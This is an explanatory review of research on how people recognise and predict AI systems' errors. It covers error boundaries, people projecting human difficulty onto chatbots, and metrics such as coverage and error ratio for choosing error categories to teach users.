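# Concepts that help people recognise and predict the errors of AI systems

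## What does it mean to predict an AI system's errors?

Predicting an AI system's error means judging, before the system answers, that its answer is likely to be wrong. People who use chatbots, translation software or diagnostic tools make this judgement whenever they decide which tasks to give the system and which to do themselves. Researchers in human–computer interaction, AI evaluation and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) have looked for ways to help them. Much of that work concerns concepts, which are short descriptions of the cases where a system tends to fail, such as "arithmetic", "obscure names" or "counting things in a photo".

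Suppose a person has a photograph of coffee mugs and wants to know how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is 4. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes this question in a set of 544 short tasks that most people find easy, and several current models got it wrong. The person first has to decide whether to give the photo to a chatbot or count the mugs themselves. If they ask the chatbot and it replies "5", they then have to decide whether to believe it or count after all.

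Before asking, the person has only the question to go on. Once the "5" is on the screen, they can also look for something odd in the reply, though with a miscount there may be little to find. Of the 303 counting failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, 173 were near misses, such as an answer off by one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls a prediction "anticipative" when a user holds back a question for fear of a poor result, and "reactive" when a user filters the outputs afterwards. In plainer words, the first is *predicting* an error and the second is *recognising* one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the same distinction, and notes that many studies of model uncertainty concern only the judgement after the answer exists.

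Experimenters can use money to measure how often people expect an AI tool to succeed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults a tool's attempts at ten diagrams and paid them 10 cents for each correct guess about whether the next attempt would succeed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents times the chance of success. People who had seen one failure in ten bid 27 cents on average, and people who had seen five bid 21 cents. By that rule, a bid of 27 cents implies an expected success rate of 54%, even though the tool had just succeeded nine times out of ten. But bids also reflect dislike of risk and doubts about one's own skill at writing the prompt,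 so they only roughly measure what people expect of the tool.

### Errors, boundaries and categories

An *error* is an output that is wrong by the standard that matters for its use. This is simple to judge with the mugs, but harder with much of what people ask chatbots for. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that an output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* by looking at a mistake's consequences. In their study, one system translates a French recording into English text, and another program uses that text to answer a question. They judge a mistranslation by whether it makes the answer wrong.

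The *error boundary* is the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a doctor who uses software that predicts hospital readmission to help decide whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient programme. The software might be wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure, and right about everyone else. The doctor's *mental model* is their picture of how the software behaves, including where they think the error boundary lies. The doctor may base this picture on different facts from those the software uses. For example, they may know that a patient skips their tablets, which the electronic records leave out.

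Bansal and colleagues used a simple game to study how people form mental models of an AI system. Workers saw shapes on an assembly line, and a system named Marvin advised them on whether each one was defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing for overriding Marvin. They couldn't judge the shapes themselves, so they could only learn when to trust Marvin. In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and started overriding it on small circles of any colour only after several more losses.

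"Small circles" is an *error category*, a description in words that a person can use to identify cases where a system errs more often than usual. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use the term "failure pattern" and stress that "often" does not have to mean "always". In their example, the description "linear equations in one variable" becomes a rule not to use the model for such equations. The error rate that justifies such a rule depends on the stakes. With Marvin's payoffs, accepting advice that is wrong with probability *p* earns 4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* cents on average, which is negative when *p* is above one in five. A worker should therefore override Marvin even in a category where it is right three times out of four.

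A *slice* is the set of cases that fit a category, such as all the photos in a collection that show snow. A set of cases with many errors isn't always useful for prediction. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) observes that a random handful of misclassified images has a high error rate but is unlikely to be coherent, so nobody could use it to judge the next image. *Domino* (2022), which describes a method for finding slices automatically, requires a slice to match a concept or attribute that an expert in the field would know. The model's score on the slice must also be lower than its score elsewhere by a chosen margin.

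*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output or delegating to a system when one should not, so it covers both decisions about the mugs. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. Their examples include a programmer who accepts insecure code and lawyers who filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases. The opposite mistake is rejecting correct advice, and a wrong mental model can lead to either mistake.

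*Team accuracy* is how often a person working with the system reaches the right final answer. *Failure prediction* is the person's judgement, made in advance, of whether the system will get a case right. Failure prediction can become perfect without improving team accuracy. Suppose a system gets 90 questions out of 100 right and a user foresees all ten errors. If the user can solve none of those ten, the pair still gets 90 right, the same as if the user had believed every answer. Stringham and colleagues make this point to argue for measuring failure prediction separately. The user still benefits from foreseeing the errors, because they know which ten questions to take to somebody else.

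### The correct answers, the system's answers and the errors

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that measured how well people understood an AI system. Every measure they knew of concerned the correct answers to the task, the system's answers, or the cases where the two differ. They write *f*(*x*) for the correct answer to a case *x*, *g*(*x*) for the system's answer, and *z*(*x*) for the error, which is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree.

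For yes-or-no questions, they picture this on a flat sheet. Each case is a point, one line separates the true yeses from the true noes, another separates the system's yeses from its noes, and the errors lie between the lines. The doctor's patients can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Age is scored from 0 to 10 across the sheet, and blood pressure from 0 to 10 up it. Suppose a patient needs the outpatient programme exactly when the age score is above 5, but the system recommends it exactly when the age score is higher than the pressure score. The true line is vertical and the system's line is diagonal, with two triangles between them. A patient at age 7 and pressure 8 is in the upper triangle, so the patient needs the programme but the system says no. A patient at age 3 and pressure 2 is in the lower triangle, so the system recommends the programme but the patient doesn't need it.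 Each triangle covers an eighth of the sheet, so if patients are spread evenly across it, the system is wrong about a quarter of them.

For any one patient, a doctor who knows two of these three facts can work out the third: whether the patient needs the programme, what the system's answer is, and whether that answer is wrong. If the doctor knows that the patient at 7 and 8 needs the programme and sees the system's "no", they can tell that the system is wrong. If they know that the answer was "no" and that it was wrong, they can infer that the patient needs the programme. If they know that the patient needs the programme and that the system errs on such patients, they can predict the "no".

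Comparing the correct answer with the system's answer works for every kind of question, but the other two inferences work only when there are just two possible answers. For example, someone who learns that "5" is the wrong number of mugs cannot tell whether the right number is 3, 4 or 6.

The comparison requires knowing the correct answers, and people often consult a system because they don't know them. Chen and colleagues distinguish *emulation* tasks, where the person already knows the answers, as in recognising objects, from *discovery* tasks, where the person does not, as in spotting fake reviews or forecasting whether a defendant will reoffend. Counting mugs is close to emulation, since a person can find the answer in about a minute. Translation is closer to discovery for anyone who does not speak the language. In the study by Han and colleagues, 45 participants could accept each machine-translated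 sentence or give up part of their reward for a professional version. Over 16 passages, participants with fluent or intermediate French got better at replacing only the sentence that mattered. Those with basic French did not, and tended to replace more sentences to be safe. The groups were small (13 to 18 people each), but the pattern is what one would expect from the framework.

Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation of a system's answer cannot help users judge whether the answer is correct unless they know something about the task. In their example, an alien who reads no human language sees "basketball" highlighted in an article that the system has filed under sport. The alien learns something about how the system sorts articles, but not whether it sorted this one correctly. Standard methods compute an explanation, such as a highlight on the most influential words, from the system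 alone, so the explanation contains nothing about the correct answer beyond what the system contains. The proof also assumes that the system's answer is already the best it can give. If a model's internal state carried some trace of a likely error that the model did not use in its answer, the proof would not apply to a tool that exposed the trace.

They also ran an experiment in which 242 people saw a model's prediction and explanation while guessing from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. When the experimenters relabelled age and education as "feature A" and "feature B", so that participants had little to judge by, agreement with the model rose from 54.32% to 70.64%. The lower figure is partly due to the design, because half of the predictions contradicted what the experimenters expected people to believe about income. The predictions were also artificial, so the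 result shows how readily people follow a model but not how well they detect its errors.

For users who don't have the correct answers, the remaining option is to rely on someone who did. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing error rates along with explanations. For instance, users could be told that a detector of fake hotel reviews is right 90% of the time when the word "Chicago" strongly influences its classification. To calculate that rate, someone with the correct answers runs the system on many past cases and records how often it is right on cases of a certain kind. The user then only has to recognise that a new case is of that kind.

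### What a concept adds to a score

The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The person with the mugs can infer from that average that a wrong answer is unlikely, but the average gives no information specific to this photo. A confidence score is more specific, but it applies to a single answer and is usually available only after the system has run.

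Knowing that AI models make mistakes when reading details from pictures helps people predict their errors. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected. On the original version of each question, their 18 models averaged 98% accuracy in mathematical and algorithmic tasks but 83% in vision. These results overstate the problem for ordinary use, since the benchmark kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed. The type of task also indicates only how likely an error is, and a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on close variants of it.

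A person can remember a phrase like "careful with details in pictures", pass it on to a colleague, and apply it to a photo that nobody has tested. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) looks at how to pass on such knowledge. Developers test how a system does on various subgroups, then show users short descriptions of what they found. Stringham and colleagues warn that if errors scatter over many small types, the types are likely to be too numerous to remember and too specific to apply widely. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) want new words for the concepts that people and machines do not share, each abstract enough to reuse and precise enough to inform. If they are right that existing words fall short, some good error categories may not have a name yet.

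People can predict a system's errors even if it doesn't fail the way people do. Anthis and colleagues give the example of the calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language. People use it without hesitation because they know what to expect of it.

An error category can fail to help its user in several ways, and evidence about one does not settle the others. Its description of the system may be false. It may be true but depend on something the user cannot check. Few people could tell whether a kind of photo was rare in the training data, for example, though anyone can see that one mug partly hides another. Or the user may apply the category correctly and still not benefit, as when a user predicts ten errors but cannot solve any of the questions.

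Concepts for recognising and predicting AI errors describe different things. Some describe a kind of task, such as counting objects in a photo. Others describe a cause of error, such as models' tendency to give the textbook answer to a famous riddle when one detail has been changed. Others describe the model's internal state, such as "It is only guessing", or a sign in the answer, such as a translated sentence that breaks off halfway. A user can check the kind of task before asking, and often the suspected cause as well. Signs in the answer can only help the user recognise an error after it has been made. An ordinary user can't see the internal state before or after the answer, unless somebody builds a tool to read it.

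## What do people expect of AI errors before anyone teaches them?

Most people first use a chatbot without having read a list of error categories, but they know a good deal about where other people go wrong. They know, for example, that someone who can't add fractions will struggle with calculus. If they apply this knowledge to the chatbot, they already have "questions that people find hard" as an error category. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit *human projection*.

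It is understandable that people predict an AI system's errors by imagining how a person would do. A typical user can't tell which tasks resemble the system's training material, but they can usually guess which ones a person would get wrong. Their predictions fail when the system's errors follow a different pattern from a person's.

### How a single mistake changes beliefs about ability

Dreyfuss and Raux build on item response theory, the statistics that test designers use to estimate pupils' ability from their answers. They assume that an observer assigns a single ability, θ, to whoever is answering and a single difficulty, δ, to each question. The chance of a correct answer, *p*(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The observer can't see θ, so estimates it from successes and failures using Bayes' rule.

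An example with invented numbers shows why failing an easy question counts for so much. Suppose a pupil is either strong or weak, with these chances of answering correctly:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong pupil | 96% | 60% |
| Weak pupil | 80% | 20% |

An observer who thinks the pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak sees the pupil fail the easy question. Weak pupils do this five times as often as strong ones (20% against 4%), so the probability that the pupil is strong drops from 50% to 17%. Failing the hard question instead would have lowered it only to 33%, because weak pupils fail that one just twice as often. A correct answer is more informative on the hard question, where it raises the probability to 75%, than on the easy one, where it raises it only to 55%.

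For this to work in general, the strong pupil's failure rate divided by the weak pupil's must be smaller on easy questions than on hard ones. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round, but its predictions need it this way.)

Projection affects how difficult an observer thinks a question is for an AI system. In the model, perceived difficulty is a weighted average, λδ<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ)δ<sub>A</sub>, where δ<sub>H</sub> is the difficulty for people and δ<sub>A</sub> is the true difficulty for the system. An observer with λ = 1 assumes a task is as difficult for the system as for a person, while one with λ = 0 knows the true difficulty for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the average from a simple account of learning in which λ is larger when the observer's evidence about the system is noisier, as it would be for a new user.

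### ChatGPT and school mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics. An average of about 41 adults, recruited online, answered each question, and the researchers measured its difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong. They gave ChatGPT the same questions in August 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5.

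ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, and the average person 67%. But ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including the easiest tenth, which people got right about 95% of the time. So knowing how hard people found a question was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would miss it. This was not true of every model. Google's Bard did worse on the questions that people found harder, and GPT-4 got roughly 95% of the set right, which left few errors to predict.

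Then 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance, while a separate group of 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten questions and stated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus. Neither group heard about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty.

Participants expected ChatGPT's success rate to fall from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest. They expected a larger fall for people, from about 85% to 30%. ChatGPT's real success rate stayed near 80% throughout, so participants overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

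The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that participants only partly projected human difficulty onto it. It might also mean that they thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics and so, like a strong pupil, would do better on hard questions. Dreyfuss and Raux tested the second explanation by looking at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. For each extra point of difficulty, these optimists lowered their estimates of people by 0.35 points, and participants in the other group lowered their estimates of ChatGPT by 0.32. The slopes are so close that projection may have been nearly complete.

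Participants' beliefs explained 39% of the variance in human performance across questions, but only 0.2% of the variance in ChatGPT's. Part of the gap arises because the human result for each question is an average over dozens of people, whereas ChatGPT's is a single right or wrong answer, which is noisier. The slopes give a fairer comparison. When participants were 10 points more confident, performance was 5.8 points better for people but only 0.6 points better for ChatGPT. Anyone could judge whether a question was hard for people, but that judgement was not a reliable guide to whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

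In another part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance of success on one hard question, saw the result on a different question, and then revised their estimate. As the model predicts, the revision depended on how hard the question they saw was. Difficulty mattered more after a success than after a failure. Based on the fitted slopes, a success on one of the hardest questions raised confidence in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy question lowered confidence by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

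### Expecting one level of ability

Assuming that an AI system has a single ability can mislead people even after they have seen plenty of evidence. Suppose an AI system is better than people at a firm's hard tasks and worse at its easy ones, so the firm should divide the work. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm never settles on this division if it judges how hard tasks are for the system entirely by how hard they are for people. When it sees the system beat people on the hard tasks, it concludes that the system has more ability and gives it the easy tasks too. A firm that starts out pessimistic may never try the system, and so never get the evidence that would change its mind.

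They also tested this in an experiment. People had a success rate of 78% on a set of grade-school problems and 23% on a set of high-school problems, while the AI's was 66% on both. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time, either to a person or to the AI, and saw each result. They then decided who should do a final batch of each kind. In one group the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. In the other it was a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave both final batches to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for the high-school problems, and 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did so.

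These groups had fewer than 60 people each. In an earlier sample of 309, people also gave the AI everything less often when it was a black box, but they didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants misjudged which problems people find harder. In the second sample, the researchers labelled the problems by school level. The evidence that a human-like presentation encourages people to give the AI everything is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing it leads to good decisions.

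*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used item response theory to study the same kind of belief. In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI system. Participants who never learned the real scores expected, on average, that another person would beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12 and that an AI would beat them by 3.0. Participants also expected an AI's performance to vary less across types of problem than a person's.

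The other participants saw the real scores after every set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 rounds, the feedback had removed most of their initial optimism. But those with an accurate partner still rated an AI about 0.6 questions higher than a person, even though Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had chosen AI systems about as accurate on each topic as the human partners.

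### Mistakes that a person would not make

Besides difficulty, people can also project onto an AI their sense of which misunderstandings are natural. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the closest match to each question in a library of questions and shows the stored answer, which the site's staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

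A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy could get two useless replies. One explains whether to install the seat in the front or the back of the car, and the other recommends a brand of baby food. A person who gave the second reply would seem not to have been listening at all. Dewey gives either reply for the same reason, which is that the wrong entry scored highest for textual similarity.

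The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. Everyone saw the same three helpful exchanges first, followed by two in which Dewey's replies were useless. One group saw misunderstandings that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable, while the other group saw stranger ones that parents had rated as equally useless. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange replies than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further.

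At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. In the group that saw strange replies, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% in the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% used it, or about 6 people compared with 15. The evidence on later use is therefore much weaker than the evidence on beliefs.

The participants' loss of trust was understandable, but it gave them a poor picture of Dewey. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange reply was no worse a sign than a reasonable one, because of how Dewey picks its answers and because it is accurate overall. One of them said on the podcast Colloquy that 95% of its answers counted as helpful. The participants didn't know how Dewey picks its answers or how accurate it is, and they had just watched it fail twice in five attempts.

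Projection extends to questions with no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), He, Shorrer and Xia had people make economic decisions and predict what a generative AI system would choose on a person's behalf. The average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the system chose.

### What one answer tells people about another

When someone answers a question on a mathematics test, it is natural to treat that answer as evidence of how they will do on the next one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked how far such inferences reach when the questions can be about anything. They describe the inferences with a *human generalization function*, which takes a question, a language model's response to it and a second question, and returns a person's belief that the model will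 get the second question right.

The study's dataset contains 18,972 examples of such judgements. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had responded to a different question and could change their estimate. The difference between the two estimates is the belief change. The survey didn't name a particular model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

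In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most pairs showed no change in people's beliefs about how a chatbot would do on one question after they learned how it did on the other. This makes sense if people think of knowledge as divided into areas, so that a correct answer about a television sitcom gives them no reason to change their minds about a chatbot's arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux also interpret the result this way, saying that people see mathematics and physics as drawing on related abilities, and mathematics and literature much less so. The single ability in their model therefore applies within a subject and doesn't have to cover everything a chatbot can do.

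Random pairs would mostly have produced no change in belief. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs that were likely to change someone's mind, and they favoured such pairs during seven rounds of the survey. This gave them more belief changes to study, but it means the dataset can't show how often people change their minds in ordinary use.

People revise their beliefs about a model consistently enough for BERT to predict when they will do so. Given one pair of test questions that had changed most people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly distinguished them 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions also fit the idea that failures on easy questions are informative. For example, BERT predicts that people will probably not revise their view of a model's ability in chemistry after it answers a simple question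 about colours correctly, but are more likely to if it gets that question wrong. Over 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a belief change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues point out that these inferences affect how well a model performs in practice, because people rely on them when deciding what to use it for. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions, but users ask the questions they believe the model can answer, which may differ between models.

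They give an example with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model scores at least as well as the first on any fixed test. But a user who finds that the first model can do only arithmetic will use it only for arithmetic, and will never get a wrong answer. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

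Whether that user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each right answer benefits the user by 1 and each wrong answer harms the user by *c*. With one question of each kind, the user's net benefit is 1 from the first model and 2 − *c* from the second. The better model leaves its user worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which is often the case for medical advice but seldom for birthday present suggestions.

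Vafa and colleagues tested whether real models show this pattern by scoring eight of them on how well their answers matched people's expectations, with different weights on mistakes. When right and wrong answers count equally, a person should use a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it. With this weighting, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest (0.569) and the small model Alpaca scored lowest (0.466). When mistakes count so heavily that a person should be 99% confident before using a model, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca scored highest (0.392).

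In the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions that a model got wrong. Both scores imply an average confidence of a little over 60% on those questions, slightly higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. So people were no better at foreseeing the errors of the more capable model, and perhaps a little worse. The difference is small, though, and the confidence levels are BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. Nobody in the study was using a model for high-stakes decisions, and the models are now about three years old.

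In one case, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which football player ended up in which position after a series of swaps. Participants who saw this became more confident that the model would solve a second, almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

### An experiment where easy errors did not matter more

All this suggests that errors on easy tasks should put people off an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues preregistered this prediction (recorded it before collecting their data), but their results did not support it. In their experiment with the diagram tool, everyone saw the same ten diagrams, which ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid an average of 23 cents per diagram to use the tool if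 it had failed on simple diagrams and 25 cents if it had failed on complex ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect. Before rounding, the difference was nearer 1 cent, with a standard error of about 1 cent, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 3 cents. Seeing two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so failing on simple diagrams could affect bids about as much as two extra errors without the experiment detecting it.

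The result also conflicts with projection less than it seems to. Participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, and in the ability model the failures lower the estimate of ability while the successes raise it. In the earlier example, a strong pupil fails the easy question and passes the hard one with probability 4% × 60%, or 2.4%, and a weak pupil does so with probability 20% × 20%, or 4%. The more natural pattern, passing the easy question and failing the hard one, has probabilities of 38.4% and 64%. Both pairs are in the ratio 3 to 5, so the observer reaches the same conclusion about the pupil's ability from either pattern.

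The numbers in the example follow the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory. When everyone has attempted the same questions, its ability estimates depend only on the total number of correct answers. In other versions, it can also matter which questions were answered correctly. Even then, someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the diagram tool could have reached much the same estimate of its ability in both conditions. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, participants saw only one new result before revising their estimate, so no other new result could offset it.

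Comparing average bids could miss a second kind of learning, in which a participant correctly identifies a category of error. Participants bid on eight new diagrams of mixed difficulty. Someone who had noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for the complex ones without changing their average.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that beliefs may have changed without affecting the bids. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task, and errors on simple diagrams did hurt these ratings slightly more. But a gap between belief and behaviour can't be the whole explanation, since the parents who saw Dewey's stranger mistakes were also less likely to choose the chatbot. Unlike a bid, though, their choice put no money at risk.

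The type of task may matter too. People learn in school which mathematics is hard, and the TIMSS questions ranged from some that everybody got right to some that more than nine in ten people got wrong. Participants expected the more complex diagrams to take more attempts, but the difference between three boxes and seven is small by comparison. If people see little difference in difficulty, a failure on an easy task is unlikely to surprise them much.

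Familiarity with AI is another possibility. Among participants who had seen five errors, those who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less when the errors were on simple diagrams than when they were on complex ones. People who follow the subject more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they had already heard that chatbots make silly mistakes. Anthis and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so it needs a separate test. If it is confirmed, projection may fade as people learn about AI, and results from 2023 may overstate how strongly people project today.

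Anthis and colleagues distinguish between whether a tool's errors match people's expectations and whether people can see a pattern in them. Failures on simple diagrams are unexpected, but the pattern is easy to notice. They propose an experiment in which the tool fails at random or whenever a label contains an unusual character. They predict that these errors would reduce use more than errors on easy tasks do.

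## What makes a category useful for predicting errors?

Even when a system's errors follow a pattern, its users may not learn it. Bansal and colleagues used their assembly-line game to test which error boundaries people can learn from experience. They varied how simple the boundary was, how cleanly it separated Marvin's bad advice from the good, and how many features each object had. Such comparisons seem uncommon. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), from the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors.

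### Simple boundaries and clean ones

Bansal and colleagues call a simple boundary *parsimonious*. They write each boundary as one or more descriptions joined by "or", and each description as one or more conditions joined by "and". For example, "red and square" is one description with two conditions, and it is more parsimonious than "red and square, or small and circular", which has two descriptions. Workers scored higher when one description covered all of Marvin's errors than when it took two. Some features are easier to notice than others, so the researchers gave different workers equivalent boundaries, such as "blue and circular" in place of "red and square".

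Workers in this game coped better with conditions joined by "and" than with alternatives joined by "or". When the number of features stayed the same, they scored higher if a single description had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues put down to the errors being more specific. So a longer description isn't always harder to work with.

Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, which may be because each error then had more possible explanations. Suppose Marvin gets a small red circle wrong, and the worker suspects that two of the circle's features are to blame. If the object has three features, there are three possible pairs, but if it has six, there are fifteen, and the worker needs to see more failures to rule out the wrong ones. A question to a chatbot has a topic, a length, a language, a style and many other features, so users are unlikely to find the chatbot's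 error boundary by elimination.

A boundary can also be noisy, or *stochastic*. In the version of the game without noise, Marvin erred on every object that fitted the description and on no others. In two noisy versions, it erred on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted, and on no others. Workers got better over time in all three versions, although the noise made it harder for them to learn when to trust Marvin. In a fourth version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half.

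The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When all the errors fit the description, a worker earns 4 cents each time they accept advice on an object that doesn't fit it. When 15% of that advice is wrong, the average drops to 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so even a worker who has learned the rule gains little from acting on it. Each group also had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those people may have tried and failed to learn, in which case the results overstate how well a typical user would do.

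Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a real boundary might be noisy. The system may use a simplified rule that gets some borderline cases wrong. The outcome may be partly random, as with hospital readmission. Or the system may use information that the person lacks, and so treat two cases differently that look identical to the person. More experience with the system won't remove this last kind of noise, though access to the missing information might.

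### When the same question gets different answers

Language models add a further source of noise: the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from this variation. They usually asked each question at least 30 times, then split the error into a consistent part and a part that varied between runs. The varying part's share of the error can range from none, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to all, for a model whose mistakes have no consistent direction.

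In three models from 2025 (Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini), the varying share was larger on questions where the model reasoned longer. Those questions also tend to be harder. But when Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, the longer runs again had a larger varying share, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

Even a complete description of a question can't always predict whether a model will get it wrong, because the model may answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on another. If a model gets each question in a category wrong on three tries out of ten, a user who knows everything about the question can still only say that the chance of an error is 30%. Knowing this is useful if the chance elsewhere is 3%, but the user will usually see the model succeed on the questions they were warned about.

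An experiment in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on or off, asking each question eight times. In all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. On a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, the rate rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model.

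The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model counts the mugs correctly on half its tries and answers "5" on the other half. Its answers vary a lot from run to run, but its wrong answers are always the same. The variation limits how well anyone can predict the error from the question. Because the wrong answers match, a user who asks again as a check and gets a second "5" has less reason to trust it than it seems.

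### Coverage and error ratio

Real error categories include some cases that the system gets right and miss some that it gets wrong, so the practical problem is deciding which categories are good enough to teach. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures. Let *W* be the set of cases that the system gets wrong, *C* the set that it gets right, and *G* the set that fits the category. Vertical bars mean "the number of cases in".

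coverage = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*W*|

error ratio = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*G* ∩ *C*|

*Coverage* is the share of the system's errors that fall in the category. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers for each right answer in the category. An error ratio of 1 means that half the answers are wrong, 0.5 means a third, and 0.33 means a quarter.

High coverage alone can mislead because a vague category covers almost everything. The category "all questions" covers every error, but it doesn't help people predict which questions a model will get wrong. Stringham and colleagues give the example of "complex problem solving", which might include many of a model's errors along with many questions it gets right.

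A high error ratio can mislead if the category is tiny. A category containing only one question, which the system gets wrong, has an infinite error ratio, but a user may never meet a similar question. The ratio also has to be compared with the rest of the system's record. Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, and GPT-3.5 did so badly on one set of mathematics questions that every subject in the set met it. A user could learn not to trust GPT-3.5 with those questions, but the cutoff would not help them decide whether to trust it more with algebra or statistics.

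In a hypothetical example, a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A category contains 60 of the questions, including 30 of the errors. Its coverage is 30/100, or 0.30, and its error ratio is 30/30, or 1.0. Half the answers in the category are wrong, compared with 7% of the others (70 out of 940).

One method that Stringham and colleagues tested ranks groups of cases by multiplying the two measures, which gives this category a score of 0.30. A category of ten questions with nine errors would score 0.81 (0.09 × 9), although it contains less than a third as many errors. The error ratio has no upper limit, so the product favours small groups in which nearly every case is an error. This ranking may suit a developer looking for a bug better than a user who can remember only one or two warnings.

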